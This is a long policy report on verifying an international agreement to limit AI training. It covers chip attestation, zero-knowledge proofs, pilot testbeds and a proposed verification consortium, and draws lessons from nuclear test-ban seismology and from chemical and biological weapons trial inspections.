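Attestation, in which a chip certifies its own software, needs the least new equipment. When a program loads, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with the same kind of key it would use to prove its location. The verifier then compares the hash with that of the agreed program. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a technical meeting in May, explains that current chips can use attestation to show that they have loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code.

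As with location checks, the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and whoever manages the keys. According to the same account, the feature typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions are not practical for serving the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. But companies have their own reasons to improve it, since it can also protect them against insiders who alter a model. Anthropic has committed to a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to tie them to a particular set of weights. An inspector could use this to confirm that some chips were serving an approved model, but would still have to find out what all the other chips were doing.

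A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a developer could use its private training records to compute a proof that a training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier then checks the proof. It is practically impossible to create a valid proof of a false statement.

The computation needed to create the proof has made the method impractical for large training runs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reviews how much computation such proofs take. One of the fastest systems took just under 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Another took about 250 seconds to prove one step of lightweight fine-tuning on a model of that size. The paper cites an earlier estimate that proving a full training run would multiply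 the work about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving one day's training would keep the same machines busy for almost 1,400 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of this work. The developer would publish hashes throughout the run, and an auditor would later choose a few steps for the developer to prove. Because a developer could invent a consistent set of records, network taps would help show that the records describe a real computation on the declared machines. They estimate that the preparations would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly repeatable results.

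That estimate is much less of an improvement on the factor of 500,000 than it appears, because it includes the extra work during training but not the work of producing the proofs. Nobody has measured it at full scale, although tests on eight H100s support its largest component. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models in which only some parts work on each piece of text, a common design among leading models. The researchers expect a usable proof of concept in about 36 months, so a treaty that had to start next year would need another method.

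### Two pilots and a plan for a bigger one

Two companies are now combining some of these methods on larger machines. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which uses both network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. It also describes a testbed where the start-up Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, decides how to attack it.

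The cluster is in Europe and belongs to a government-funded research institute that uses it for real work, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. The two sides agree before testing starts to publish the results even if they are bad. Neither company's account gives results yet, but Lucid's rules are a good model for a national programme, which must also be free to report failures.

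The most ambitious plan is IFP's proposal for a national AI Verification Consortium, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead together with industry. IFP proposed it a month after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in July 2026, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The consortium would set goals, fund engineers and give them hardware to experiment on. The field is short of people, and the hardware is expensive. IFP puts a single advanced server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at over $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes at tens of millions.

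The consortium would run a prize contest based on mock agreements. Each team would receive a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt, which is enough for several hundred H100s, and would use it for real AI work. The teams would agree on rules for using their chips and would install equipment to check each other's compliance. They could win prizes by breaking the rules undetected or by proving that another team had broken them. IFP suggests that AI companies and national AI institutes, such as the American and British ones, could take part.

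Such a contest would test detectors against cheats who could change their plans as they learned how the detectors worked, which an ordinary laboratory experiment does not do. It would also measure how often cheats escaped and how often teams accused honest rivals, two figures that a foreign government would want to know. To get a fair estimate of false accusations, the organisers would need to reward honest teams too. If prizes went only to successful cheats and accusers, teams would have little reason to behave like a country that was keeping a treaty.

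IFP also wants the consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre. Devices that work well individually may interfere with each other, slow the chips down or leave gaps when combined, and only a complete site can show what the whole system costs. IFP expects this to take a series of pilots. It wants American intelligence agencies to help test the site by attacking it, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a verification programme modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests.

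This proposal comes closer than any other to a deliberate proof of concept. If it worked, other governments could visit a building where a company was doing useful work under inspection. The attacks by American agencies would probably convince the American government more than the Chinese government, because the agencies would have good reason to keep their best methods secret, even from the engineers. China would find the evidence more persuasive if a Chinese team chose its own attacks and used its own equipment.

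### From one rack to a national fleet

So far, these projects most strongly support the claim that other states could copy the methods. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin have published instructions for reproducing their set-up. A foreign laboratory can repeat the work with equipment already on sale. The methods can also distinguish training from inference, which partly supports the claim that inspectors could detect what a treaty bans. The experiments have not yet shown that the methods can distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

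There is still little evidence that a system would catch a state trying to hide something, though Lucid's red team may produce more. Cankaya's design could plausibly let outsiders trust the results without learning secrets, but no two rivals have tried it. A pilot on one rack cannot show that a government would keep the system running for years, or that anyone would act on a breach.

A national fleet would be much harder to check than a rack. All the named chips in these experiments came from Nvidia, while a real fleet would include chips from Google, Huawei and others. Kimpson's declared work came from a single model about 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, but a commercial data centre runs many models, and demand changes from hour to hour. The detector would need recordings of every kind of declared work, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the effort of making them would grow. Each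 site would also need taps, trained staff and physical security. Owners volunteer the racks used in pilots, whereas a national fleet includes military sites and possibly undeclared ones.

At that scale, inspectors would spend much of their time working out what had caused alarms. Cankaya points out that a failed check could mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in a chip's memory. The treaty would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but a cheat would always have an excuse if they accepted every fault as an accident. Cankaya therefore wants tests to find out which false alarms are common, and a procedure for investigating alarms that both sides have agreed in advance. A national programme is well placed to run those tests, because it could install the equipment in a few dozen ordinary data centres for a year and publish how many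 alarms each site had and what caused them.

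## Did national seismic research make nuclear test bans possible?

Project Vela, which IFP would like to copy for AI, began in 1959, when the United States doubted that anyone could check a ban on underground nuclear tests. The project funded much of the research that later made such checks possible. If national research can persuade a rival government that a treaty is verifiable, the history of the test bans should include an example.

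The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear tests but has never entered into force.

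### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion under the Nevada desert, and for the first time all the radioactive material stayed underground. The weapons laboratory at Livermore wanted a way to test without fallout, because it sometimes had to wait three weeks for a safe wind. But the physicists Brown and Bethe noticed that containing an explosion underground might also be the best way to hide it. A contained explosion releases no debris for aircraft to collect, sends out no radio pulse and makes little sound. It still shakes the ground, so only seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes, could detect it from a distance.

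An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes rock in some directions and pulls it in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. In 1958 the direction of this "first motion" was the only way to tell explosions from earthquakes that experts on both sides accepted. It often fails in practice because a weak signal emerges gradually from background noise, so nobody can be sure which way the ground first moved.

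Small explosions were also easy to confuse with other ground vibrations. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American testing, announced that seismometers had detected Rainier only up to 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a record from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996) write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the record contained many other wiggles of about the same size from the same day, and that about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as strong as Rainier's.

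### The network that experts designed in 1958

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused to send scientists to discuss this, saying that a test ban was a political question. President Eisenhower insisted that the scientists meet before the diplomats, and in May 1958 Khrushchev gave way. But the Soviets expected the experts to settle the details of a treaty they considered certain, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

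The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That left between 20 and 100 unidentified events a year that someone would have to inspect on site.

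Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on Penney's proposal. Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October, and the nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked.

### New data that weakened the case

Just before the pause, the United States carried out Hardtack II, a test series with several underground explosions. In January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that, based on the new data, an explosion of a given size seemed to make weaker waves than Rainier had suggested. If so, far more earthquakes would resemble it, and the Geneva network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion.

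By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to three estimates. Romney put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above at 20,000 a year, when it is about 7,500. He also underestimated the network's ability to detect small events and the strength of the signal an explosion would produce. All three errors made a ban look harder to verify. Hardly anyone had recorded an underground explosion by 1959, so errors were likely, but a number given to Congress can shape policy long before anyone corrects it. Early error rates for AI detectors, such as Kimpson's, are about as unreliable.

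Scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, also calculated that a bomb exploded in a big enough underground cavity would barely disturb the surrounding rock. Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban, had suggested the work. The seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like one kiloton. Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would pay to invent ways to cheat.

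Somebody has to look for ways to cheat, or the treaty's members will learn about them from the first country to use one. Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, helped present the theory to the Soviets. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner soon judged that a tenfold reduction was more realistic. It is also much cheaper to describe a way to cheat than to carry it out. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig the cavity, even though they were not trying to keep it secret. A red team that attacks an AI verification system should therefore report what each attack would cost at full scale, as well as whether it could work.

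### The same data, two national answers

In November and December 1959, scientists from both sides met again to go over the Hardtack results. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes from the transcripts how they divided by nationality on almost everything, including whether the American seismometer was good enough, whether the cavity theory was sound, and which measurements to use. The Soviets left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans objected that leaving out inconvenient readings was bad statistics.

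These choices led to different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this modest gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans concluded that there were 25,000, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000.

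Later measurements suggest that the answer depends on the rock at the test site. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. On that basis, the modern figures in Richards and Zavales imply about 9,000 earthquakes a year for an explosion in Nevada and about 2,700 for one in the harder rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The American figure was too high for either site. The Soviet figure was about right for the Kazakhstan site, where the Soviets had not yet tested a bomb underground.

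Barth found no sign that either government had told its scientists what to conclude. The American scientists disagreed about whether a ban was desirable, but they all took the American side on the measurements. The Soviet scientists had the American data but did not trust it. They had not chosen the instruments or helped design the tests, and they knew the new conclusions suited the American opponents of a treaty. Publishing the results of a national AI pilot might persuade a neutral expert, but a rival's delegation could dispute them in the same way.

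### What Vela bought

The Berkner panel's main recommendation was that the American government spend about $18 million a year on better seismic instruments and research. Before 1960 the government had given pure seismology about $0.7 million a year. It provided the money the panel recommended, and the Defense Department managed the work through Project Vela, whose seismic branch was called Vela Uniform.

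The most useful thing Vela funded was a worldwide network of about 125 seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States, that all recorded in the same format. Before then, institutions had rarely shared their seismic records. The network's records also helped establish the theory that continents move. Six of the new stations and one in Sweden detected the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961.

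Some of the research was discouraging. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated from the signals that it had gone off about 130 km down, when the real depth was about 350 metres. Rules that the Soviets had proposed would have required inspectors to treat Gnome as an earthquake.

On balance, though, monitoring became easier. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than 100. Seismometers in deep boreholes turned out to be five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface. As confidence grew, the United States asked for fewer inspections on Soviet soil.

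| Date | Inspections a year that the US wanted | Inspections a year that the USSR would accept |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No fixed number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The discovery that did most to solve the problem came too late for these talks. In 1963 seismologists reported that most earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the biggest they had seen from comparable explosions. Analysts could therefore compare the surface waves with the faster waves that travel through the Earth's interior, instead of guessing which way the ground first moved. By the late 1960s this and other advances had brought monitoring up to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built Penney's network.

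### Why did the 1963 treaty leave out underground tests?

According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev accepted a ban in July 1963 that covered only the atmosphere, space and the sea because it avoided the issue of inspections. The treaty, which the foreign ministers signed on 5 August, doesn't mention verification. Each government relied on its own instruments to detect tests in those places. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

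One explanation is that the technology was not ready. An internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) states that a comprehensive ban was impossible in 1963 because the two sides disagreed about how to verify it. Barth also attributes the narrower treaty to the unresolved dispute over small explosions.

The number of inspections made a practical difference. In 1962 American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. If one of 15 such events were a secret test and inspectors chose which to visit at random, seven inspections would have a 47% chance of finding it, and three would have a 20% chance. But officials could not use seismology to determine how high that chance needed to be. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*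 (Burr and Montford, 2003).

Powerful people on both sides also had other reasons to resist a test ban. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that the United States needed to test in every environment to keep its lead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict that a government that fears what inspectors would find will refuse inspection even if it has no plan to cheat.

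If doubts about verification had been the main obstacle, better seismology should have removed it. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the agency told other departments in July 1965 that three inspections a year would now detect as much as seven would have in 1963. That December it estimated that American instruments would leave about eight events a year above magnitude 4.75 unidentified. By May 1966 the estimate had fallen to about one unidentified earthquake a year above the proposed threshold.

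Over the same period the Joint Chiefs became more opposed. In December 1964 they said they did not object to a ban with adequate verification. By January 1966 they held that a comprehensive treaty would harm national security, partly because they wanted to test warheads for missile defence. That June they objected that a country could hide a test in the aftershocks of an earthquake, and that even if the test were exposed, nobody could prove the accusation. They also opposed relying on the Air Force's monitoring stations because these were secret, which would also have made the stations of little use for convincing anyone else. Meanwhile the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections and refused technical talks, saying that the obstacles were political.

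So technical doubt was a good reason for caution in 1959, but it had become a weak one by 1966. In 1963 it probably mattered most as an argument for people who already wanted to keep testing, since Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate and wanted the Joint Chiefs' support. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) trace the difficulty to a longer conflict within American policy between seeking safety by developing nuclear weapons and seeking it by controlling them. Many governments now seem to be in a similar position over AI. If their officials want the capability that a treaty would ban, they will respond to better detection by looking for other objections.

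Rainier helped the 1963 treaty by showing that a country could keep testing underground, which had little to do with detection. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the United States keep testing underground on a large scale.

### False accusations under the threshold treaty

On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Seismometers anywhere in the world can detect and identify an explosion of that size, so the question became whether a test had exceeded the limit. An AI treaty that allowed small training runs and banned large ones would raise the same question about the size of a run.

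American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions with a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them much better. Formulas that seismologists published later give an expected magnitude of 6.08 for an explosion there of exactly 150 kilotons, the treaty's limit. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit, and would wrongly conclude that the Soviets had broken the treaty.

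American experts knew about this problem. They had exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, a scientific panel agreed in 1977 that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but as a precaution it recommended only about half of what the data suggested. With half the correction, the 150-kiloton test would still look like about 265. Van der Vink and Paine blame the panel's choice for the government's repeated charges in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. With the best correction, every Soviet test was consistent with a yield of 150 kilotons or less, allowing for ordinary measurement error.

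Officials also misdescribed that error. American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and a country planning to cheat could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

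As a remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of some past tests, so that the other could calibrate its formula, but only after ratification. The Senate held off on ratifying partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so the data that could have settled those doubts did not arrive until June 1988. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by having the parties exchange calibration data, such as power readings from training runs of known size, before ratification.

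### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site was a private project. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and three around the US site in Nevada. In July a team from the University of California, San Diego, installed the first seismometers. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project aimed to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a ban. The group expected the permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, to detect explosions of a few tons at the test site. It estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

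The Soviets had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so for the first months the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. Their installation in 1986 showed that Moscow would let Americans put instruments next to its most important test site, which some people had assumed it would never do. In 1979 the Soviets had accepted an American proposal for a station near Moscow, but the United States withdrew the proposal after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. NRDC reported that the project helped win over moderate members of the House of Representatives, which voted on 8 August 1986 to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest American tests. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

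The Reagan administration was less impressed, and would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. In 1987, members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

In a Russian account of the joint project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit the project with getting the official talks moving again. Van der Vink and Paine also see it as a turning point for monitoring inside the Soviet Union, though Paine worked for NRDC. The stations' influence is hard to separate from that of Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted agreements with the West. But the stations gave American politicians visible evidence that Soviet policy had changed.

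### The experiment that both governments ran

The administration's preferred method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to work out how to compare methods. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the dispute with two nuclear explosions, one in each country, that both sides would measure at the test site.

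The Nevada test took place in August 1988, and the Semipalatinsk test followed on 14 September. CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismometers, which American officials had called unreliable, put it at 140 kilotons, as planned. The CORRTEX result did not prove a violation, because the method could be off by about 30%. The White House nevertheless announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

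The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules for the threshold treaty. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes ratification to the success of the joint experiments. The contrast with 1959 supports that view. In 1959 the Soviets argued about measurements that Americans had made in Nevada with American instruments. In 1988 the Soviets brought their own instruments to Nevada and the Americans took theirs to Kazakhstan, so each side could check the other's method against its own. But the Cold War was also ending, and by 1990 the 150-kiloton limit required little sacrifice from either side.

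Van der Vink and Paine are more critical of CORRTEX, which works only if the tester announces the explosion and lets the other side drill a hole beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests. They argue that the administration promoted it partly because of this limit, to keep negotiators busy with the old treaty and away from a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded its limits as an advantage. Two governments could run a similar experiment with AI, each measuring a training run in the other's data centre. This would be worth doing, but it would not help them find undeclared data centres.

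### The road to a complete ban

The main nuclear powers stopped testing before they negotiated a treaty that required them to stop. The Soviet Union's last test was in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a one-year pause a year later. France stopped in April 1992, and that autumn Congress imposed a nine-month pause on US testing against President Bush's wishes. Van der Vink and Paine wrote in 1993 that monitoring was no longer a serious constraint, so the remaining question was whether the United States was willing to give up testing.

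By then American and Russian scientists were running a joint network with 11 stations working in the former Soviet Union and more to come. When formal negotiations began in January 1994, planners had designed a global network of about 20 arrays and 30 single stations. They expected it to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Europe, Asia and North America. Penney's plan had called for more than three times as many posts, though its designers expected weaker detection.

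According to the Seismological Society of America, Vela and the Defense Department programmes that followed it supplied the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. That seems a fair account of where the methods came from, but the decision to use them depended on much more than the research. The United States was the first to sign the comprehensive treaty, on 24 September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The international monitoring system has kept improving since then, although the treaty it was built to verify is still not in force.

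## Did national trial inspections pave the way for chemical and biological weapons treaties?

Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Treaties on chemical and biological weapons are harder to verify from a distance, which makes them more like an AI treaty. A plant that makes an ingredient for medicines may also be able to make one for nerve gas, and equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow anthrax. Inspectors usually have to go inside a plant to find out what it is doing, and its owner wants to keep recipes, customers and costs secret from competitors.

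In both fields, governments tested inspections on their own territory before deciding whether to accept international ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections, opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. The biological trials had encouraging results too, but in 2001 the United States rejected the agreement that would have introduced inspections, and nothing has replaced it.

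### One day at a West German chemical plant

In the late 1980s the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva with 40 member states, had a long, untested draft of the chemical weapons treaty. The draft sorted chemicals into lists called schedules. In the treaty's final form, Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and other chemicals with hardly any civil use, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some civil uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. To test the draft, governments ran "national trial inspections", in which their own officials played the part of international inspectors at a domestic plant.

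*Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported in March 1989 that the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had recently run trial inspections, and that up to 15 more countries planned to do so within weeks. Reports from West Germany, France, Egypt, Austria and Australia bring the number of countries to at least 11. Australia submitted a report to the Conference on Disarmament as late as February 1992.

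The American trial took three days in February 1989 at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, that made chemicals usable in weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency carried it out under an agreement with the chemical industry's association. The plant's owner, a subsidiary of the Dutch company Akzo, volunteered to take part.

West Germany described its trial inspection in detail in a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). It had chosen a plant that was hard to inspect. The plant made a Schedule 2 chemical used in medicines, resins and corrosion inhibitors, but it also made about 30 other products with the same equipment, inside a much larger chemical complex. It produced the chemical for only a few weeks a year and could switch to another product within a week. The inspectors had to check whether the company had made as much of the chemical as it declared, and whether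 it had made any Schedule 1 chemicals.

About two weeks beforehand, officials visited the plant to agree which tanks and pipes the inspectors would see, where they would take samples and which papers they could read. Five inspectors then did the work in one day, on 9 February.

The inspectors checked the quantities by comparing what went into the plant with what came out. Chemists know roughly how much product a tonne of raw material yields. As a made-up example, if each tonne yields 0.8 tonnes, a plant that bought 125 tonnes should be able to account for about 100 tonnes of product. The inspectors traced the real figures through purchase receipts, sales lists, weighing records and the stock in the tanks. The company withheld the names of its suppliers and customers, and process details such as temperature and pressure.

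Nerve agents contain phosphorus, mustard gas contains sulphur and chlorine, and some older chemical weapons contain arsenic. According to the company, none of its samples should have contained any of these elements, so the inspectors mixed the samples together and tested for all four. This could reveal a banned chemical without revealing the company's recipe. The results stayed locked up at the plant.

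The declared quantities were right to within measurement error, and the mixed sample was clean. West Germany called the trial a success, but reported that the inspectors found it difficult to follow a product through equipment with so many possible routes. They also could not rule out that the company had made the same chemical elsewhere in the complex, where they did not look. The report said that a large chemical company could hardly falsify so many interlocking records, but that this did not apply to smaller firms or isolated units. AI inspectors could similarly compare a declared training run with electricity bills and chip purchases, but they would have the same difficulty at a small site with few records.

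The treaty kept much of what the trials had tested. International inspectors normally negotiate an agreement with the host country about each Schedule 2 plant, covering many of the points that West German officials settled on their first visit. The inspectors can stay for 96 hours. A separate annex protects confidential information, and a 1991 study from IAI, an Italian research institute, drew on the trials to suggest improvements to the draft's confidentiality rules. But the draft already included a model agreement for individual plants in 1988, so the trials seem to have led to refinements more than to new procedures.

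### How can a host protect its secrets?

Routine inspections cover only the plants that a country declares. To cover undeclared plants, the United States proposed in 1984 that any member could demand inspections of any other member's chemical plants, without limit. The Soviet Union accepted these "challenge inspections" in principle in 1987. According to Lewis, China, India and Brazil were among the developing countries that found the idea too intrusive and too much like an accusation. Britain suggested limiting the number of challenges and keeping the accusing country off the inspection team, which would also reduce the risk of industrial espionage.

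Challenge inspections could also expose military secrets, including those of the countries that wanted them. According to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, Britain's Ministry of Defence completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years to find out whether a site could show that it was obeying the treaty while protecting national security, particularly where the work was sensitive. The government sent the Geneva conference a 25-page analysis, the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

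The British exercises helped shape "managed access", the compromise the treaty adopted. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off screens and limit chemical tests to showing whether a listed chemical is present. It may also let inspectors into only some buildings, provided the inspectors choose which. But a host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

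Suppose inspectors suspect that a hangar contains nerve gas, when it actually contains a secret aircraft. The host could drape a sheet over the aircraft and let the inspectors test the air, the floor and the drains. The inspectors would get good evidence that nobody had stored nerve gas there, while learning little about the aircraft.

Managed access eases the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but it works best when inspectors can answer their question with a simple test. A laboratory can find the traces that nerve agents leave, but a forbidden training run leaves a model on disks, which the owner can erase or carry away before inspectors arrive. AI inspectors therefore have good reason to want a record made while the chips are running, as in Cankaya's design.

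Governments have been reluctant to use challenge inspections. Rosenberg noted in *Allergic Reaction* (summer 2001) that nobody had requested one in the treaty's first four years. The British practice inspections therefore remained some of the best evidence of how the procedure would work, although the host and the inspectors had been on the same side.

### What Washington and Moscow showed each other

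The two countries with the largest stocks of chemical weapons also arranged to test verification on each other. On 23 September 1989 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on exchanging data and experimenting with verification. According to an American fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the United States had wanted such an agreement since 1984 and hoped it would help in negotiating, ratifying and implementing the world treaty.

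In the first phase the two sides exchanged general information about their weapons and visited each other's sites. They finished this in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The second phase called for more detailed data and five inspections by each side, and did not take place until 1994.

By then the treaty had been open for signature for more than a year. The demanding half of the experiment could help with ratification and with training inspectors, but it came too late to influence the decision to agree to a treaty. In 1990 a limited exchange had apparently been enough for two governments that already wanted a ban. If the United States and China ever reach a similar point over AI, they may not need to finish a large programme of joint tests before signing an agreement.

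### A dozen visits to vaccine plants and laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a large biological weapons programme. In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary agreement, that would require countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random and could investigate suspected violations.

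Several governments ran trial visits during the talks. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) lists 11 reports from 1996 to 2000. Britain and Brazil worked together at a vaccine and serum plant, and the five Nordic countries chose a factory making biological medicines. Iran reported on a vaccine plant, and Spain and Australia each reported on a biological defence site.

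Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits, half of which included foreign observers or involved more than one country. The conclusion each time was that such visits would increase confidence in the treaty and that hosts could protect confidential information. These trials were better evidence than a West German ministry inspecting a West German company, at least in that more outsiders were present.

The United States reported no trials of its own to the negotiators. Congress had called for trials in a November 1999 law that reflected the drug industry's worries. FAS and industry representatives quoted the law's warning that a single strain of bacteria can account for much of a company's investment, and that losing that strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

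The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon held its first trial the following March at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington. One team toured the building, interviewed staff and read documents, while another acted as host and judged whether the draft rules protected military secrets. But the government never completed the thorough assessment the law required, according to CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004).

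### Why did the United States reject the protocol?

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol, even with changes. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had just supported it as the basis for a final agreement.

Mahley's main argument, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that nobody could make a useful list of places to inspect. Ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to making weapons. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and they often moved. Countries would declare a nearly random selection, inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection, and most visits would be in countries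 unlikely to cheat. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide useful, accurate or complete information.

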